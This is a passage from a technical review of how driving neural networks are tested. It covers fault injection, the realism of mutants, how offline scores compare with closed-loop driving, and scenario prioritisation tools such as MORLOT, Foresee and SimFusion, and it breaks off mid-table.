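With the best combinations, an average of 94.3 percent of the images in a cluster shared a cause, and the clusters captured an average of 96.7 percent of the planted causes. The methods remained reliable when some causes accounted for less than 10 percent of the failures. An engineer still has to look at the images to name the cause, but in an earlier user study by the same group, five random images from each cluster were enough.

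This is the best evidence so far that clustering can recover real causes, and it includes a steering model. But poor lighting changes the whole image, which makes it fairly easy to detect from visual features. Clustering would probably do worse on a weakness learned in training, which may affect images that have little visible in common, such as bends of a certain radius in different weather and scenery.

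A method can also find every cause and still overcount them. If it split the poor-lighting failures into five clusters, each containing only dark images, both percentages could still be perfect. An engineer would lose a little time looking at duplicates, but an evaluation that treats every cluster as a fault would count five faults instead of one.

### Faults in sensors and computing hardware

A driving system can also fail because a camera is out of position or a memory chip returns the wrong value. *FaultGene* (Yuan and Kurdahi, 2026) tests such faults with a hardware-in-the-loop setup, in which the driving software runs on a real embedded computer while a simulator supplies the camera images and moves the car. Yuan and Kurdahi delay or drop images, misalign the cameras, and flip individual bits in the processor. A language model writes the test scenarios from an ordinary driving scenario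 and a description of the fault.

The researchers used 600 combinations of scenario and fault to develop the generator and 200 others to evaluate it, on a modular driving system and an end-to-end steering model. They measured how many scenarios ran successfully and whether the faults had similar effects to those in ADDT, an earlier test system that both researchers had worked on. They counted the effects as similar if the same scenarios and software modules were the most vulnerable, even if the success rates differed. With 10 percent of the camera images dropped, for example, the modular system completed 55 percent of overtaking drives in ADDT and 62 percent in FaultGene, but overtaking was the most vulnerable scenario in both. Agreement with ADDT is weaker evidence than agreement with an unrelated system would be, because the researchers had used ADDT drives as references when developing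 the generator.

Yuan and Kurdahi also estimate how long a test campaign with 20 fault types and 1,000 drives would take. They assume that preparing each fault type takes 12 hours by hand and 10 minutes with FaultGene, so FaultGene would shorten the campaign from 440 hours to about 203. Their experiments covered a narrower range of faults than this estimate assumes.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, flip two bits at a time in the stored weights of OpenPilot, an open-source driver assistance system. Standard memory error correction can repair one flipped bit but not two. They test four traffic scenarios with five types of fault, such as unintended acceleration or steering to the left, and run each pairing 20 times, for a total of 400 closed-loop simulations, or online tests.

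Zhao and colleagues compare their choice of bits with random bits, and with random choices among the 20 or 50 most influential weights. They also compare flipping the bits at a random moment with waiting for a dangerous one, such as when the car is already close to the vehicle ahead. They record unsafe following distances, lane departures and collisions, and how soon these occur. Drives without a planted fault show how often these events happen anyway.

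These two experiments test whether a model can tolerate a broken chip, which is separate from whether it learned to drive properly. A flipped bit can corrupt the weights of a well-trained model and make it fail, and a model that never learned to handle shaded bends will fail even on perfect hardware. The results therefore do not show whether a test selection metric can find flaws from training.

Researchers can plant faults in the output of the perception software without choosing a cause for them. In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026) ran 18,356 simulations of cars crossing an intersection without traffic lights, and distorted the information passed to the control software in 9,661 of them. Five of their six distortions, including missed and phantom vehicles, significantly raised the odds of a collision. A missed vehicle could result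 from a dirty camera or a badly trained detector, so this design can measure how dangerous an error is but can't identify its cause.

### Whether planted faults resemble real ones

Mutation is useful for evaluating a method only if the method would do about as well on real faults as on mutants. There is good evidence that this holds for ordinary software, including a study at Google in which tests written to kill mutants also detected real bugs. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski, 2025) tests whether it holds for DNNs.

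They collected 86 real faults from four public datasets, each with a faulty version and a repaired one. They mutated each repaired version with DeepCrime and DeepMutation++, ran each model five times, and calculated the killing probability of every test input for the mutants and for the real fault. If a mutant is realistic, the same inputs should expose both it and the real fault.

They compared mutants with real faults using two measures, coupling strength and behavioural similarity. For example, three inputs might have killing probabilities of 1.0, 0.4 and 0 for a mutant, and 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 for the real fault. The smaller values for each input are 0.6, 0.4 and 0, which add up to 1.0. Coupling strength divides this sum by the mutant's total of 1.4, giving 0.71. Behavioural similarity divides it by the sum of the larger values, 2.8, giving 0.36.

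A study needs to measure both coupling strength and behavioural similarity because a mutant can have high coupling strength without behaving much like the real fault. If a real fault is so severe that the model gets nearly everything wrong, almost any input that exposes a mutant will expose the fault too. Coupling strength will then be close to 1 for almost any mutant, but behavioural similarity will be low for a mild mutant.

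DeepCrime's mutants, made before training, scored significantly higher on both measures than those that DeepMutation++ made from finished models, and the advantage was consistent across individual operators. These results support basing operators on real mistakes and are evidence against the mutants that TEASMA uses, which take less compute to make. Changing a few weights in a finished model is closer to a memory error than to anything a developer would do during training.

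Part of the gap in behavioural similarity could come from a difference in severity. DeepMutation++ discards mutants whose quality falls below a threshold, and the fairly mild ones it keeps can't behave much like a severe fault. The difference in severity would not lower coupling strength in the same way, so the coupling result is more convincing.

The evidence is weaker for driving models. Ahmed and colleagues excluded faults in regression programs, so their study has no steering models. Real faults are also hard to reproduce. According to figures cited in the study, researchers reproduced only about 3 percent of the deep learning faults reported on GitHub and Stack Overflow, and these may not be typical.

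Real faults are also often more complicated than planted ones. DeepCrime makes one change at a time, such as replacing the loss function, while *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* points out that a real fault may combine several. Applying DeepCrime repeatedly could produce such combinations, but the number of possible mutants would grow quickly.

Researchers also filter mutants to suit their experiments. *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems* (2025) uses DeepCrime to test tools that locate and repair faults. For regression models, it keeps only mutants whose average loss is between 1.5 and 5 times the original model's. This sensibly excludes faults that are invisible or obvious, but the results don't show how well the tools would handle a fault that raises the average loss by only 10 percent. Such a fault could still be dangerous in a car if all the extra error occurred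 on one type of bend.

Most of DeepCrime's operators imitate programming mistakes that make a model worse in general, while test selection for driving mainly aims to find specific situations that an otherwise good model handles badly. A more direct test would be to remove images of shaded bends from the training data, retrain the model several times, and count how many of the images a method selects show shaded bends. The researchers would also need to retrain with the same number of randomly chosen images removed instead, to separate the effect of the missing bends from that of having less data.

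## Comparing recorded-image tests with closed-loop driving

Most of the evidence on steering models so far comes from counting wrong outputs on recorded images. These counts are useful only if a model with fewer wrong outputs also keeps the car on the road more reliably. Several studies have tested this by running the same models both on recorded images and in closed-loop driving.

### How errors grow or fade

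Suppose a model steers 0.5 degrees too far to the left on every image. When it drives, each command turns the car a little further left. At 30 km/h, a car with 2.8 metres between its axles is 11 centimetres off course after one second. After three seconds it is almost a metre off, because it has turned more and travelled further in the wrong direction.

This calculation assumes the model doesn't correct the car's drift, but a good model does. If it steers back by 1 degree for every half metre the car is off centre, and straightens the car as it returns, the same error moves the car only about 25 centimetres off centre. Tests on recorded images from a well-driven car can't distinguish these two models, because the car in the recording never drifted.

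Recovery can also make a large error harmless. Suppose the model steers 10 degrees wrong on one image and correctly on the rest. At 20 images a second, the wrong command lasts a twentieth of a second and turns the car by about 1.5 degrees. If the model corrects this within the next second, the car ends up at most about 20 centimetres off its line. An evaluator who counts errors above 2.5 degrees would still record one failure for this model and none for the one that drove off the road.

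Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *LaWanle*, tested both effects on newer end-to-end models, which plan a path instead of predicting a steering angle. They used AlpaSim, Odyssey and HUGSIM, three simulators that reconstruct real streets from recorded drives. When they placed a model called garage where the human driver had been, its planned path strayed from the human's by more than their limit on 2 to 3 percent of images inside junctions. This rose to 12 percent when garage drove the car through junctions itself.

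They also started cars in slightly wrong positions before a turn. On the approach, the models corrected heading errors of 3 degrees by 10 metres before the junction. But turning the car by 4 degrees at the junction entry made the garage model fail 3 of 17 turns that it otherwise passed, and WA-JEPA fail 14 of 44. Moving the car sideways by 5 centimetres caused one failure in 176 runs.

In the most convincing experiment, Gao and colleagues tried to prevent failures. They took 71 failed turns and, as the car drove, rotated each planned path to cancel its current heading error, typically by less than 2 degrees. The car then completed 36 of the turns without incident. When they rotated the paths by the same angles but in random directions, it completed only three. Small heading errors were therefore a cause of these failures.

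### Three models in 90 scenarios

Ul Haq and colleagues compared offline and online tests on three Udacity models, Autumn, Chauffeur and Komanda. They scored offline tests by the mean absolute error (MAE) over a whole scenario, and online tests by the maximum distance from the centre of the lane (MDCL). They capped this distance at 1.5 metres and divided it by 1.5, so a car that strayed at most 0.9 metres scored 0.6.

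A scenario fails offline if the mean absolute error (MAE) in steering angle is at least 0.1, which corresponds to 2.5 degrees, a limit derived from a one-metre drift. It fails online if the maximum distance from the centre of the lane (MDCL) is at least 0.7, or about one metre. The online limit is stricter than the 1.5 metres at which the car counts as having left its lane.

The models were trained on real images but had to drive in a simulator, so the researchers first checked whether simulated images were an acceptable substitute. They generated 100 simulated drives and found real clips with similar steering for 92 of them. The average difference in MAE between a simulated drive and its matching real clip was 0.027 for Autumn, 0.023 for Komanda and 0.080 for Chauffeur. They accepted simulated images because all three averages were below 0.1.

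That limit is loose. Chauffeur's MAE on the whole Udacity test set is only 0.055, which is less than the average difference. The difference exceeded 0.1 for a third of the clips, and Chauffeur did worse on the simulated version of each. Some of its failures in the simulator may therefore come from unfamiliar graphics.

For the main comparison, the researchers generated 90 scenarios that together covered every pair of settings, such as snow on a curved road. They ran each model on images recorded while the simulator steered the car, then let the model steer through the same scenario. The verdicts from the two tests differed in 45.5 percent of scenarios for Autumn, 63.3 percent for Chauffeur and 60.0 percent for Komanda.

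The rank correlation between MAE and MDCL was below 0.5 for all three models. MDCL is capped at 1.5 metres, which may have lowered the correlations because every car that strays at least that far gets the same score. If 72 of the 90 drives had reached the cap, the highest possible correlation would have been 0.70.

### The offline test as a detector

Treating the offline test as a detector of online failures makes these results clearer. Each scenario that fails offline counts as an alarm.

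| | Autumn | Chauffeur | Komanda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios that failed online | 76 | 72 | 76 |
| Offline alarms | 37 | 15 | 24 |
| Online failures caught | 36 (47%) | 15 (21%) | 23 (30%) |
| Online failures missed | 40 | 57 | 53 |
| False alarms | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Failures expected in as many random scenarios | 31 | 12 | 20 |
| Offline passes that failed online | 40 of 53 | 57 of 75 | 53 of 66 |

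The models almost always failed online in scenarios that offline testing had flagged, but they failed at least 80 percent of all scenarios online, so flagging scenarios at random would usually have been right too. The Autumn model failed 36 of its 37 flagged scenarios, compared with about 31 expected from 37 chosen at random. Offline testing therefore did better than random selection, but only by about five failures.

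Passing offline was weak evidence that a model would pass online. In online tests, the Autumn model failed 84 percent of all scenarios and 75 percent of those it had passed offline. In one scenario, a model's steering error stayed below 1 degree on every image, yet the car strayed more than 1.5 metres from the lane centre when the model drove.

Ul Haq and colleagues claim in their abstract that large offline errors "always" led to severe safety violations, but their table has two borderline exceptions, one for Autumn (MAE 0.104, MDCL 0.667) and one for Komanda (MAE 0.109, MDCL 0.695). They explain that the roads were short and that the cars would have drifted further on longer ones.

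These results agree with an earlier study by Codevilla and colleagues (2018), which also found a weak correlation between offline error and driving quality. According to Ul Haq and colleagues, that study found two ways to strengthen the correlation. One was to add images from cameras facing 30 degrees to the left and right, which show views that a car would see only after turning away from the road. The other was to replace the mean squared error with the MAE, which gives less weight to brief, large errors that a car may recover from.

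### When an offline test might be enough

A simulation could take 20 to 30 minutes, so Ul Haq and colleagues looked for conditions under which a tester could trust the offline result and skip the simulation. They used the first 90 scenarios to find which of the 32 settings affected agreement between the two tests. They then generated more scenarios that varied those settings and ran a program that learns if-then rules from examples. They tested each rule on new scenarios until they knew its accuracy to within about 10 percentage points.

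The best rule for predicting when the two tests would agree covered Chauffeur on straight roads with pavement beside them. It was right in 90 percent of the few scenarios available at first, but in only 71 percent after further testing, so a tester who used it to skip simulations would get the wrong verdict for more than a quarter of those skipped. The most accurate rule predicted that the tests would disagree for Autumn on curved roads, and they did 95 percent of the time.

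Learning such rules also takes a long time. Measuring an accuracy of 71 percent to within 10 points takes about 80 scenarios, or 40 hours at half an hour per scenario. The rules for the three models had little in common, so a tester would probably have to repeat the work for each new model.

Ul Haq and colleagues conclude that offline results can't reduce the effort of online testing. They looked for conditions under which a tester could trust both passes and alarms from offline tests, but the alarms alone were reliable without such conditions. Skipping the simulation after every alarm would have saved 76 of the 270 online runs, with only two wrong verdicts. However, recording the offline images took one simulator run for each of the 90 scenarios. If those runs take as long as online tests, a tester would need to be testing at least four models to save any time.

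Offline testing is enough for a network that doesn't control the car, because its errors can't affect the next image. Ul Haq and colleagues give the example of a system that only warns the driver.

### The replication on a small physical car

Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2019) reported an earlier version of this comparison, without Komanda, in *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks*. Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2023) repeated the comparison in *Model vs system level testing of autonomous driving systems* because they disagreed with three of its assumptions.

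The comparison rested on three assumptions. The first was that real and simulated drives were comparable if the steering was similar, even when the images looked quite different. The second was that labels from the simulator's autopilot suited the model under test, although the two might follow different paths and see different images. The third was that the average error over a whole drive would reveal the errors that caused a failure. But if a model is off by 1 degree on 740 images and by 10 degrees on the last 60 before it leaves the road, its average error is only about 1.7 degrees, so it passes.

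Stocco and colleagues used a Donkey Car, a small radio-controlled car with a camera, and a simulated copy of it. The track, printed on a mat, was 11 metres long and 52 centimetres wide. They trained new versions of Autumn and Chauffeur for the real and simulated tracks, and the training data included examples of how to return to the road after drifting.

To compare images, they recorded 31 real drives and used CycleGAN, an image-translation network, to make each image look simulated without changing the scene. The average difference in MAE between real and translated images was at most 0.06, so this part of the original finding held. When they reanalysed 31 of the original pairs, Autumn's errors differed greatly in 30. The translated images matched more closely, partly because each was made from the real image it was compared with.

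The averages also understate the differences in individual drives. When Autumn was trained on simulated images, its average difference was 0.01, but 32 percent of the drives differed by 0.1 or more. Positive and negative differences must have cancelled out.

For the main comparison, Stocco and colleagues caused failures by adding fog, blur, noise and other disturbances to the camera images while the car drove. They measured the error only over the last three seconds before the car left the road. They labeled each image with the human steering from the most similar training image of the same part of the track. They also tried averaging the error over the whole drive, as in the original study.

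| Setting and model | Error averaged over | Failures caught, of 18 | False alarms, of 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator, Autumn | Whole drive | 7 | 0 |
| Simulator, Chauffeur | Whole drive | 9 | 0 |
| Simulator, Autumn | Last 3 seconds | 16 | 0 |
| Simulator, Chauffeur | Last 3 seconds | 18 | 0 |
| Physical car, Autumn | Last 3 seconds | 16 | 4 |
| Physical car, Chauffeur | Last 3 seconds | 18 | 5 |

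(The paper prints 16 for Chauffeur on the physical car, but its totals and text imply 18. For the whole-drive method, the text gives different disagreement rates from the table, and the numbers here follow the table.)

The offline and online results agreed in 83 to 100 percent of cases with the new method. Stocco and colleagues therefore reject the earlier finding that offline tests miss most failures, and argue that testers can see accumulating errors in the model's outputs if they examine the right ones.

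Testing a model on images from the last three seconds before a failure isn't really an offline test, because a tester can only find those images by first driving the car until it fails, and the images depend on the model's earlier steering. Stocco and colleagues showed that a model's outputs are usually wrong shortly before a failure, which is compatible with Ul Haq and colleagues' finding that a test without driving often gives no warning of the failure.

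The design also makes agreement easier to achieve. All the failing drives had disturbed images and all the safe drives had clean ones, so a program that only detected fog, blur and noise could have got every case right. Safe drives with disturbed images would have been a useful control. The 18 safe cases for each model came from a single lap, which takes about eight seconds at top speed, so they are far from independent.

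The false alarms on the physical car came from safe driving. In one of Autumn's false alarms, the human driver was correcting the car's course after a bend while the model steered straight. In another, the driver steered about 10 degrees into a bend and the model steered 16. The car stayed on the track, so the model's errors were just a different driving style. The error limit was also stricter than in the original study. A full turn on this car is 16 degrees, so the limit of 0.1 means 1.6 degrees instead of 2.5.

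### Offline scores for newer models

Many newer end-to-end models plan a path for the next few seconds, and a separate controller steers the car along it. The traditional offline score for these models is displacement error, the average distance between the planned path and the path the human driver took. *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) points out that a plan can score well offline and still be hard for the controller to follow.

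NAVSIM, a benchmark made from recorded drives, instead scores each four-second plan on collisions, staying on the road, time to a possible collision, comfort and progress. A plan that leaves the road scores zero. The last three measures have weights of 5, 2 and 5, so a plan that gets 0.8 for progress and passes every other check scores (5 + 2 + 5 × 0.8)/12, or 0.92. The other vehicles follow their recorded paths whatever the plan does.

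*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares published offline scores with results from Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short closed-loop routes in a simulator. It reports a rank correlation of -0.36 between displacement error and driving score across seven models. However, the seven pairs in its table give -0.14, and leaving out TCP, the outlier and the oldest in style, changes this to +0.37, which would mean that larger errors go with better driving. Displacement error therefore doesn't predict how these models rank on driving score.

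NAVSIM scores matched the Bench2Drive ranking much better, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across eight models. But the eight range from weak to very good, which makes them easier to rank. Among the five with the highest NAVSIM scores, the correlation is only 0.60. Bench2Drive scores also vary by about 5 points between runs of the same model, so some of the order could be due to chance.

SafeDrive had the largest mismatch, ranking third on NAVSIM and fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues blame overcautious driving, which brings penalties for going too slowly. Their explanation is doubtful because the version of Bench2Drive they used reports slow driving separately, and SafeDrive scored higher for progress than two models that beat it on Bench2Drive.

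Comparing versions of one model removes some of these differences. *iPad* (2025) tests 20 versions of a single driving model, saved at different points in its training. Versions with better overall offline scores and better progress also drove better on Bench2Drive, but those with better collision scores drove worse. The paper suggests this is because real drivers react to the car, which is not simulated in its offline test.

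Offline scores may still identify very poor models. In *DriveE2E* (2025), the model with the largest displacement error also drove worst in closed loop. However, UniAD came first in closed loop even though VAD had the best offline score.

Gao and colleagues provide the most detailed comparison for newer models because they tested turns separately. Four released models successfully planned 86 to 95 percent of NAVSIM's recorded turns. When the same models drove, they passed 9 to 68 percent of turns, even though the rules were more lenient.

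| Model | NAVSIM score | Turns passed, AlpaSim | Turns passed, Odyssey | Turns passed, HUGSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| garage | 88.6 | 54% | 41% | 51% |
| AutoVLA | 89.2 | 19% | 13% | 42% |
| DrivoR | 90.1 | 13% | 38% | 54% |
| WA-JEPA | 91.7 | 9% | 33% | 68% |
| Recorded human drive | 94.5 | 100% | 89% | 88% |

On AlpaSim, the four models rank in exactly the reverse order of their NAVSIM scores, while on HUGSIM they rank in almost the same order. This is partly because models tend to do best on the benchmark their developers used, and developers had used AlpaSim to evaluate garage and HUGSIM to evaluate WA-JEPA and DrivoR. With only four models, the exact correlations mean little, but developers evidently can't use NAVSIM scores to predict which of these models will turn most reliably in a given simulator.

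A closed-loop score can hide the same weakness if it combines many kinds of driving. Garage and WA-JEPA both score 0.46 overall on HUGSIM, although WA-JEPA passes 68 percent of the turns and garage 51 percent. Most HUGSIM scenarios add other vehicles, some of which steer towards the car, so the overall score depends mainly on how a model reacts to traffic. Gao and colleagues calculate that failed turns account for only 8 to 12 percent of the points models lose.

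## Scoring methods that search for or order driving scenarios

Offline tests miss some failures, so testers also have to run drives in a simulator, but they can't run every possible one. Scenario generators search for failing drives, while ordering tools take an existing set of drives and try to put the failing ones first. Researchers judge both kinds of tool by what they find in a limited time, but they measure this in several ways, and the ranking of tools can change with the measure.

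### What the scores count

The simplest score is the number of failures a tool finds within a time budget, such as four hours of simulation. Another score, the time to the first failure, suits a developer who plans to stop and investigate as soon as anything goes wrong. But it depends on a single drive, so luck affects it a great deal.

Some studies list several safety requirements, such as staying in the lane, not hitting pedestrians and obeying traffic lights, and report the share for which a tool finds at least one violation. A tool that finds violations of two out of six requirements scores 33 percent, however many failures it finds. The share of valid scenarios measures how many of a generator's scenarios are usable, since some are not, such as a road that crosses itself. If 100 of 400 generated roads are unusable, this share is 75 percent.

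To score diversity, researchers group similar failures, often by clustering them as they do with mispredicted images, then count the groups or measure how evenly the failures are spread across them.

In an invented example, tools A and B each run for four hours. Most of the crashes tool A finds are into the same parked van at slightly different speeds, while those tool B finds involve several different obstacles.

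| Merging rule | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Count every crash | 40 | 15 |
| Merge crashes into the same obstacle at similar speeds | 12 | 11 |
| Merge all crashes into the same obstacle | 3 | 9 |

Tool A finds far more crashes, but tool B finds three times as many kinds of crash under the broadest rule for merging crashes into kinds. Under the middle rule, the two tools find almost the same number of kinds. As with clusters of mispredicted images, the ranking depends on the merging rule, so researchers need to publish the rule they use.

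### Weighting APFD by simulation time

APFD, the score for how early an ordering reveals failures, treats every test as equally expensive. This is reasonable for digits, but one simulated drive can take several times as long as another. The cost-weighted version uses simulation time instead of positions in the list:

APFDc = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_m) / (m × T)

Here *T* is the time needed to run all the tests, *m* is the number of failing tests, and rᵢ is the time that remains after the midpoint of failing test *i*. Suppose tests B and D fail and take 2 and 5 minutes, while A and C pass and take 10 and 3 minutes. The orders C, B, D, A and A, B, D, C both put the failing tests in second and third place, so both have an ordinary APFD of 0.5. When weighted by running time, the first order scores (16 + 12.5)/(2 × 20), or 0.71. The second scores 0.36 because it starts with the ten-minute test, which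 passes. A random order averages 0.5.

*Single and Multi-objective Test Cases Prioritization for Self-driving Cars in Virtual Environments* (Birchler, Khatiri and colleagues, 2023) used this score to evaluate MO-SDC-Prioritizer, which orders lane-keeping tests before anyone runs them. The tool describes each test by 16 features of its road, such as its length and number of left turns, and compresses these into ten. A genetic algorithm then improves 100 candidate orders over 4,000 generations. It tries to make each road differ from the one before it and to run short tests early, and tests near the start of the list count more towards both objectives. The final order balances the two.

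The researchers compared the tool with random orders and with a greedy algorithm, which repeatedly picks the test that adds the most variety per second of simulation. They also tried a version of the tool that combines variety and simulation time in a single objective. The tests ran in BeamNG, a simulator with detailed vehicle physics, and a test failed if the car went more than two metres from the centre of its lane. The table shows how many failing tests each method ran in the first 20 percent of the running time. The figure for random ordering comes from the best of the random orders.

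| Driver | Failing tests in the suite | Random | Greedy | MO-SDC-Prioritizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeamNG's driver, cautious | 312 of 1,178 | 87 | 203 | 234 |
| BeamNG's driver, aggressive | 2,543 of 5,638 | 154 | 394 | 469 |
| Driver.AI | 1,045 of 5,630 | 225 | 760 | 845 |

MO-SDC-Prioritizer had the highest cost-weighted APFD on all three suites, and its worst order beat the best order from every other method. Its average was about 3 percent above the greedy algorithm's 79.5 percent. The paper reports a 25.5 percent improvement over random orders, but those averaged 49.9 percent, so the gap must be about 32 percentage points.

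The counts for the aggressive driver also look wrong. Running the tests in random order for a fifth of the total time should reveal about a fifth of the 2,543 failing tests, or roughly 500, so the reported 154 can't be a count for the whole suite. The counts in the other two rows are plausible.

Ordering the tests took at most 0.45 percent of the time needed to run them. For Driver.AI, ordering took under 25 minutes for a suite that takes 106 hours to run, and the resulting order found 85 more failing tests than the greedy order in the first 21 hours. The tool needs an estimate of how long each test takes, which the researchers got from earlier runs.

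Part of the gain over random orders probably comes from running short tests first, which finds more failures per hour even if short tests are no more likely to fail. When the researchers examined the trade-off between variety and running time, the orders that had the most variety and ran long tests earliest had the lowest scores. A baseline that ran the shortest tests first would show how much variety adds, but the study doesn't include one.

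The study also provides little evidence about neural networks that steer by camera, because both of its drivers know the exact shape of the road and can't fail because of shade or glare. Ali's 2025/26 doctoral thesis, *Testing Deep Learning Systems*, comes closer to that problem by combining road shape with records of how learned driving models behaved. The combination cut running time by up to 89 percent while keeping most of the failing tests, and it found failures earlier than ordering tests randomly or by road shape alone.

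### The tool competitions

Researchers also run competitions in which every tool is given the same task. The contest at SBFT, the International Workshop on Search-Based and Fuzz Testing, used to compare scenario generators. *SBFT Tool Competition 2024* (Biagiola and Klikovits, 2024) describes the 2024 edition, in which three tools generated tests meant to make two driving agents leave their lane. The organisers scored the tools on the number of failures and the diversity of the failing tests, as in *SBFT Tool Competition 2023 Cyber Physical Systems Track* (2023).

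More recent contests use existing tests. *ICST Tool Competition 2025* (Birchler, Klikovits and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest at the International Conference on Software Testing, Verification and Validation (ICST) in which tools had to select tests. In the 2026 contests at ICST and SBFT, tools had to order them instead. According to Researchr's *Competition Overview*, the web page for the ICST contest, the orderings should be new and cost-effective.

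In *SBFT Tool Competition 2026*, Aryan, Birchler and colleagues (2026) drew test suites at random from SensoDat, a collection of more than 32,000 simulated drives with known results, so they could score each tool's ordering without running a simulator. They used a random order as the baseline. They reported ordinary and cost-weighted APFD, the simulation time before the first and last failing tests, and the time each tool took to prepare and to order the tests.

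*ITEP4SDC at the SBFT 2026 Tool Competition* (Gullu, Shah and Pfahl, 2026) describes the competition's only entry, a tool that uses the curvature, angles and length of a test's road to predict how likely the test is to fail. Its orders averaged an APFD of 0.79, against 0.50 for random orders, and reached the first failing test in 62 percent less simulation time.

These averages exclude the 35,659 of 41,600 suites (86 percent) that the tool failed to order. If the organisers had used a random order for those suites, the tool's average APFD would have been about 0.54. The simulation times may also be misleading, because the suites the tool did order may have been shorter than the others. Aryan and colleagues disclose the failures and call for an investigation, but a competition score should include the failed suites.

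Their printed formula for cost-weighted APFD is also unusual because it adds 1/(2*m*), where the standard formula counts half the duration of each failing test. In a suite with a single failing test, this adds 0.5, so a good order can score almost 1.5. This probably explains why random orders averaged 0.52 in the contest instead of 0.50.

### Reinforcement learning and an uneven collision check

*Many-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of DNN-Enabled Systems* (2022) introduced MORLOT, which changes a scenario while the car is driving. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the highest rewards. Each action makes a small change to the vehicle ahead, a pedestrian or the weather. For most requirements, the reward rises as the car gets closer to a violation. MORLOT keeps a separate table of expected rewards for each of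 six requirements. At each step, it uses the table for whichever requirement is closest to being violated, among those that haven't been violated yet.

The original MORLOT experiment tested TransFuser, an end-to-end autonomous driving system, in CARLA, a simulator of town traffic. MORLOT caused more violations than random generation and earlier search methods. In *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison with random generation. They used the same three roads and four-hour budget but ran each method 20 times instead of ten.

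In the published code, they found a setting that changed how the program recognised a collision. In MORLOT's runs, a crash counted if the simulator's collision sensors detected it, because the code then set the distance between the two objects to the value that counts as a violation. For random generation, the default setting ignored the sensors and counted a crash only if the calculated distance fell to zero. In most crashes that the sensors detected, this distance stayed slightly above zero, so the program did not count them for random generation.

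The table shows the average number of violations in four hours.

| Road | MORLOT | Random, distances only | Random, with sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 6.15 | 1.70 | 6.20 |
| Left turn | 16.35 | 5.50 | 15.35 |
| Right turn | 5.45 | 1.10 | 5.30 |

Random generation was never credited with a collision with the vehicle ahead when only distances were checked, but it averaged 9.2 of them on the left turn alone when sensors were used. MORLOT and the corrected baseline each violated two to four of the six requirements in every run, with no significant difference between them. A test with 20 runs could miss a small advantage, but the average numbers of violations differed by at most 7 percent. MORLOT had appeared three to five times as good as the baseline when the two were checked differently.

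MORLOT unsurprisingly learned little in four hours. It describes each situation by 19 variables, including speeds, positions and the height of the sun. Even if each variable had only three levels, there would be more than a billion possible situations, and at 20 decisions a second MORLOT could encounter at most 288,000 of them in four hours. Giamattei and colleagues also suspected that some of the six rewards conflicted or gave no useful guidance. For example, neither method ever made the car hit a fixed object such as a traffic sign, so MORLOT never received the large reward for doing so.

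They therefore built a new agent with a single objective. It uses a neural network instead of a table, so it can handle continuous values such as speed without dividing them into levels. The agent learned an effective strategy in most scenarios and significantly outperformed random generation. Reinforcement learning can help, but this result is narrower than the original claim because the new agent does not try to violate as many different requirements as possible.

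### Starting from near misses

Foresee, the tool in *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, starts from drives that the car completed safely. It uses recorded positions, speeds and turning rates to look for near misses, where a small change in another road user's behaviour might have caused a collision. It cuts a clip of 6 or 10 seconds around each of the riskiest moments and runs four altered copies of the clip. These may replace the nearest vehicle with another model or change its steering angle.

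The main experiment used 120 routes on one CARLA map, with situations such as vehicles running red lights or obstacles appearing after a turn. It tested two end-to-end systems, InterFuser and Transfuser, and left out routes where they had already failed. Only collisions with a pedestrian, another vehicle or a roadside object counted as failures, so leaving the lane without hitting anything did not count.

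One baseline chose moments at random, and the other used SelfOracle, which predicts failures by detecting unusual camera images. Both then cut and altered the clips in the same way as Foresee, so the methods differ only in how they choose moments. The table shows the average number of collisions over three repetitions, with 10-second clips and up to four moments per drive.

| System | Random | SelfOracle | Foresee |
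|---|---|---|---|
| InterFuser | 32.7 | 65.0 | 93.7 |
| Transfuser | 20.7 | 23.3 | 28.3 |
| Total | 53.3 | 88.3 | 122.0 |

The paper's main results are that Foresee found 128.70 percent more failures than random choice and 38.09 percent more than SelfOracle. These figures are totals across the driving systems tested and mostly reflect InterFuser. On Transfuser, the gains were 37.06 and 21.38 percent, and the researchers describe the effect over random choice as very small. Choosing moments when other road users were nearby found 34 collisions on Transfuser, compared with Foresee's 28, but required testing about twice as many moments.

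The researchers also tested a 10-second clip starting at every second of every InterFuser drive. This exhaustive search found 233 collisions in 66.5 hours (3.5 per hour), while Foresee found 94 in 6.4 hours (14.6 per hour). Some of the 233 are probably the same crash counted several times, since clips that start one second apart show nearly the same events.

### Mixing cheap and costly simulators

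Foresee saves time by simulating only part of a drive. In *SimFusion*, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) instead run some scenarios in a simpler, faster simulator. The simpler simulators give the ADS exact object positions and use a simple model of how a car moves, which makes them 1.8 to 4 times as fast as CARLA or BeamNG. The team ran 592 scenarios in both kinds of simulator and trained classifiers to predict whether the two verdicts would agree. During a search, SimFusion uses the simpler simulator if the predicted probability of agreement is above 0.8.

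The simulators gave the same result in 78.5 percent of scenarios for Autoware Mini, a modular ADS, and 62.3 percent for FrenetiX, a motion planner. Nearly all of these were safe drives. Fewer than 10 percent of the failures in the low-compute simulators also occurred in the high-compute ones. The paper says the low-compute simulators' errors were mostly missed failures, but the precision and recall in its footnote imply that false alarms were more common.

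To get a fair count, the researchers reran every reported failure in the compute-intensive simulator and kept only those that recurred. They compared SimFusion with searches in a single simulator and with a surrogate-model method, which predicts how dangerous a scenario is and skips the simulation when the prediction is clear enough. The table shows the average number of confirmed failures over six runs, with the share of failure clusters covered in brackets.

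| Scenario and budget | Cheap only | Costly only | Surrogate | SimFusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
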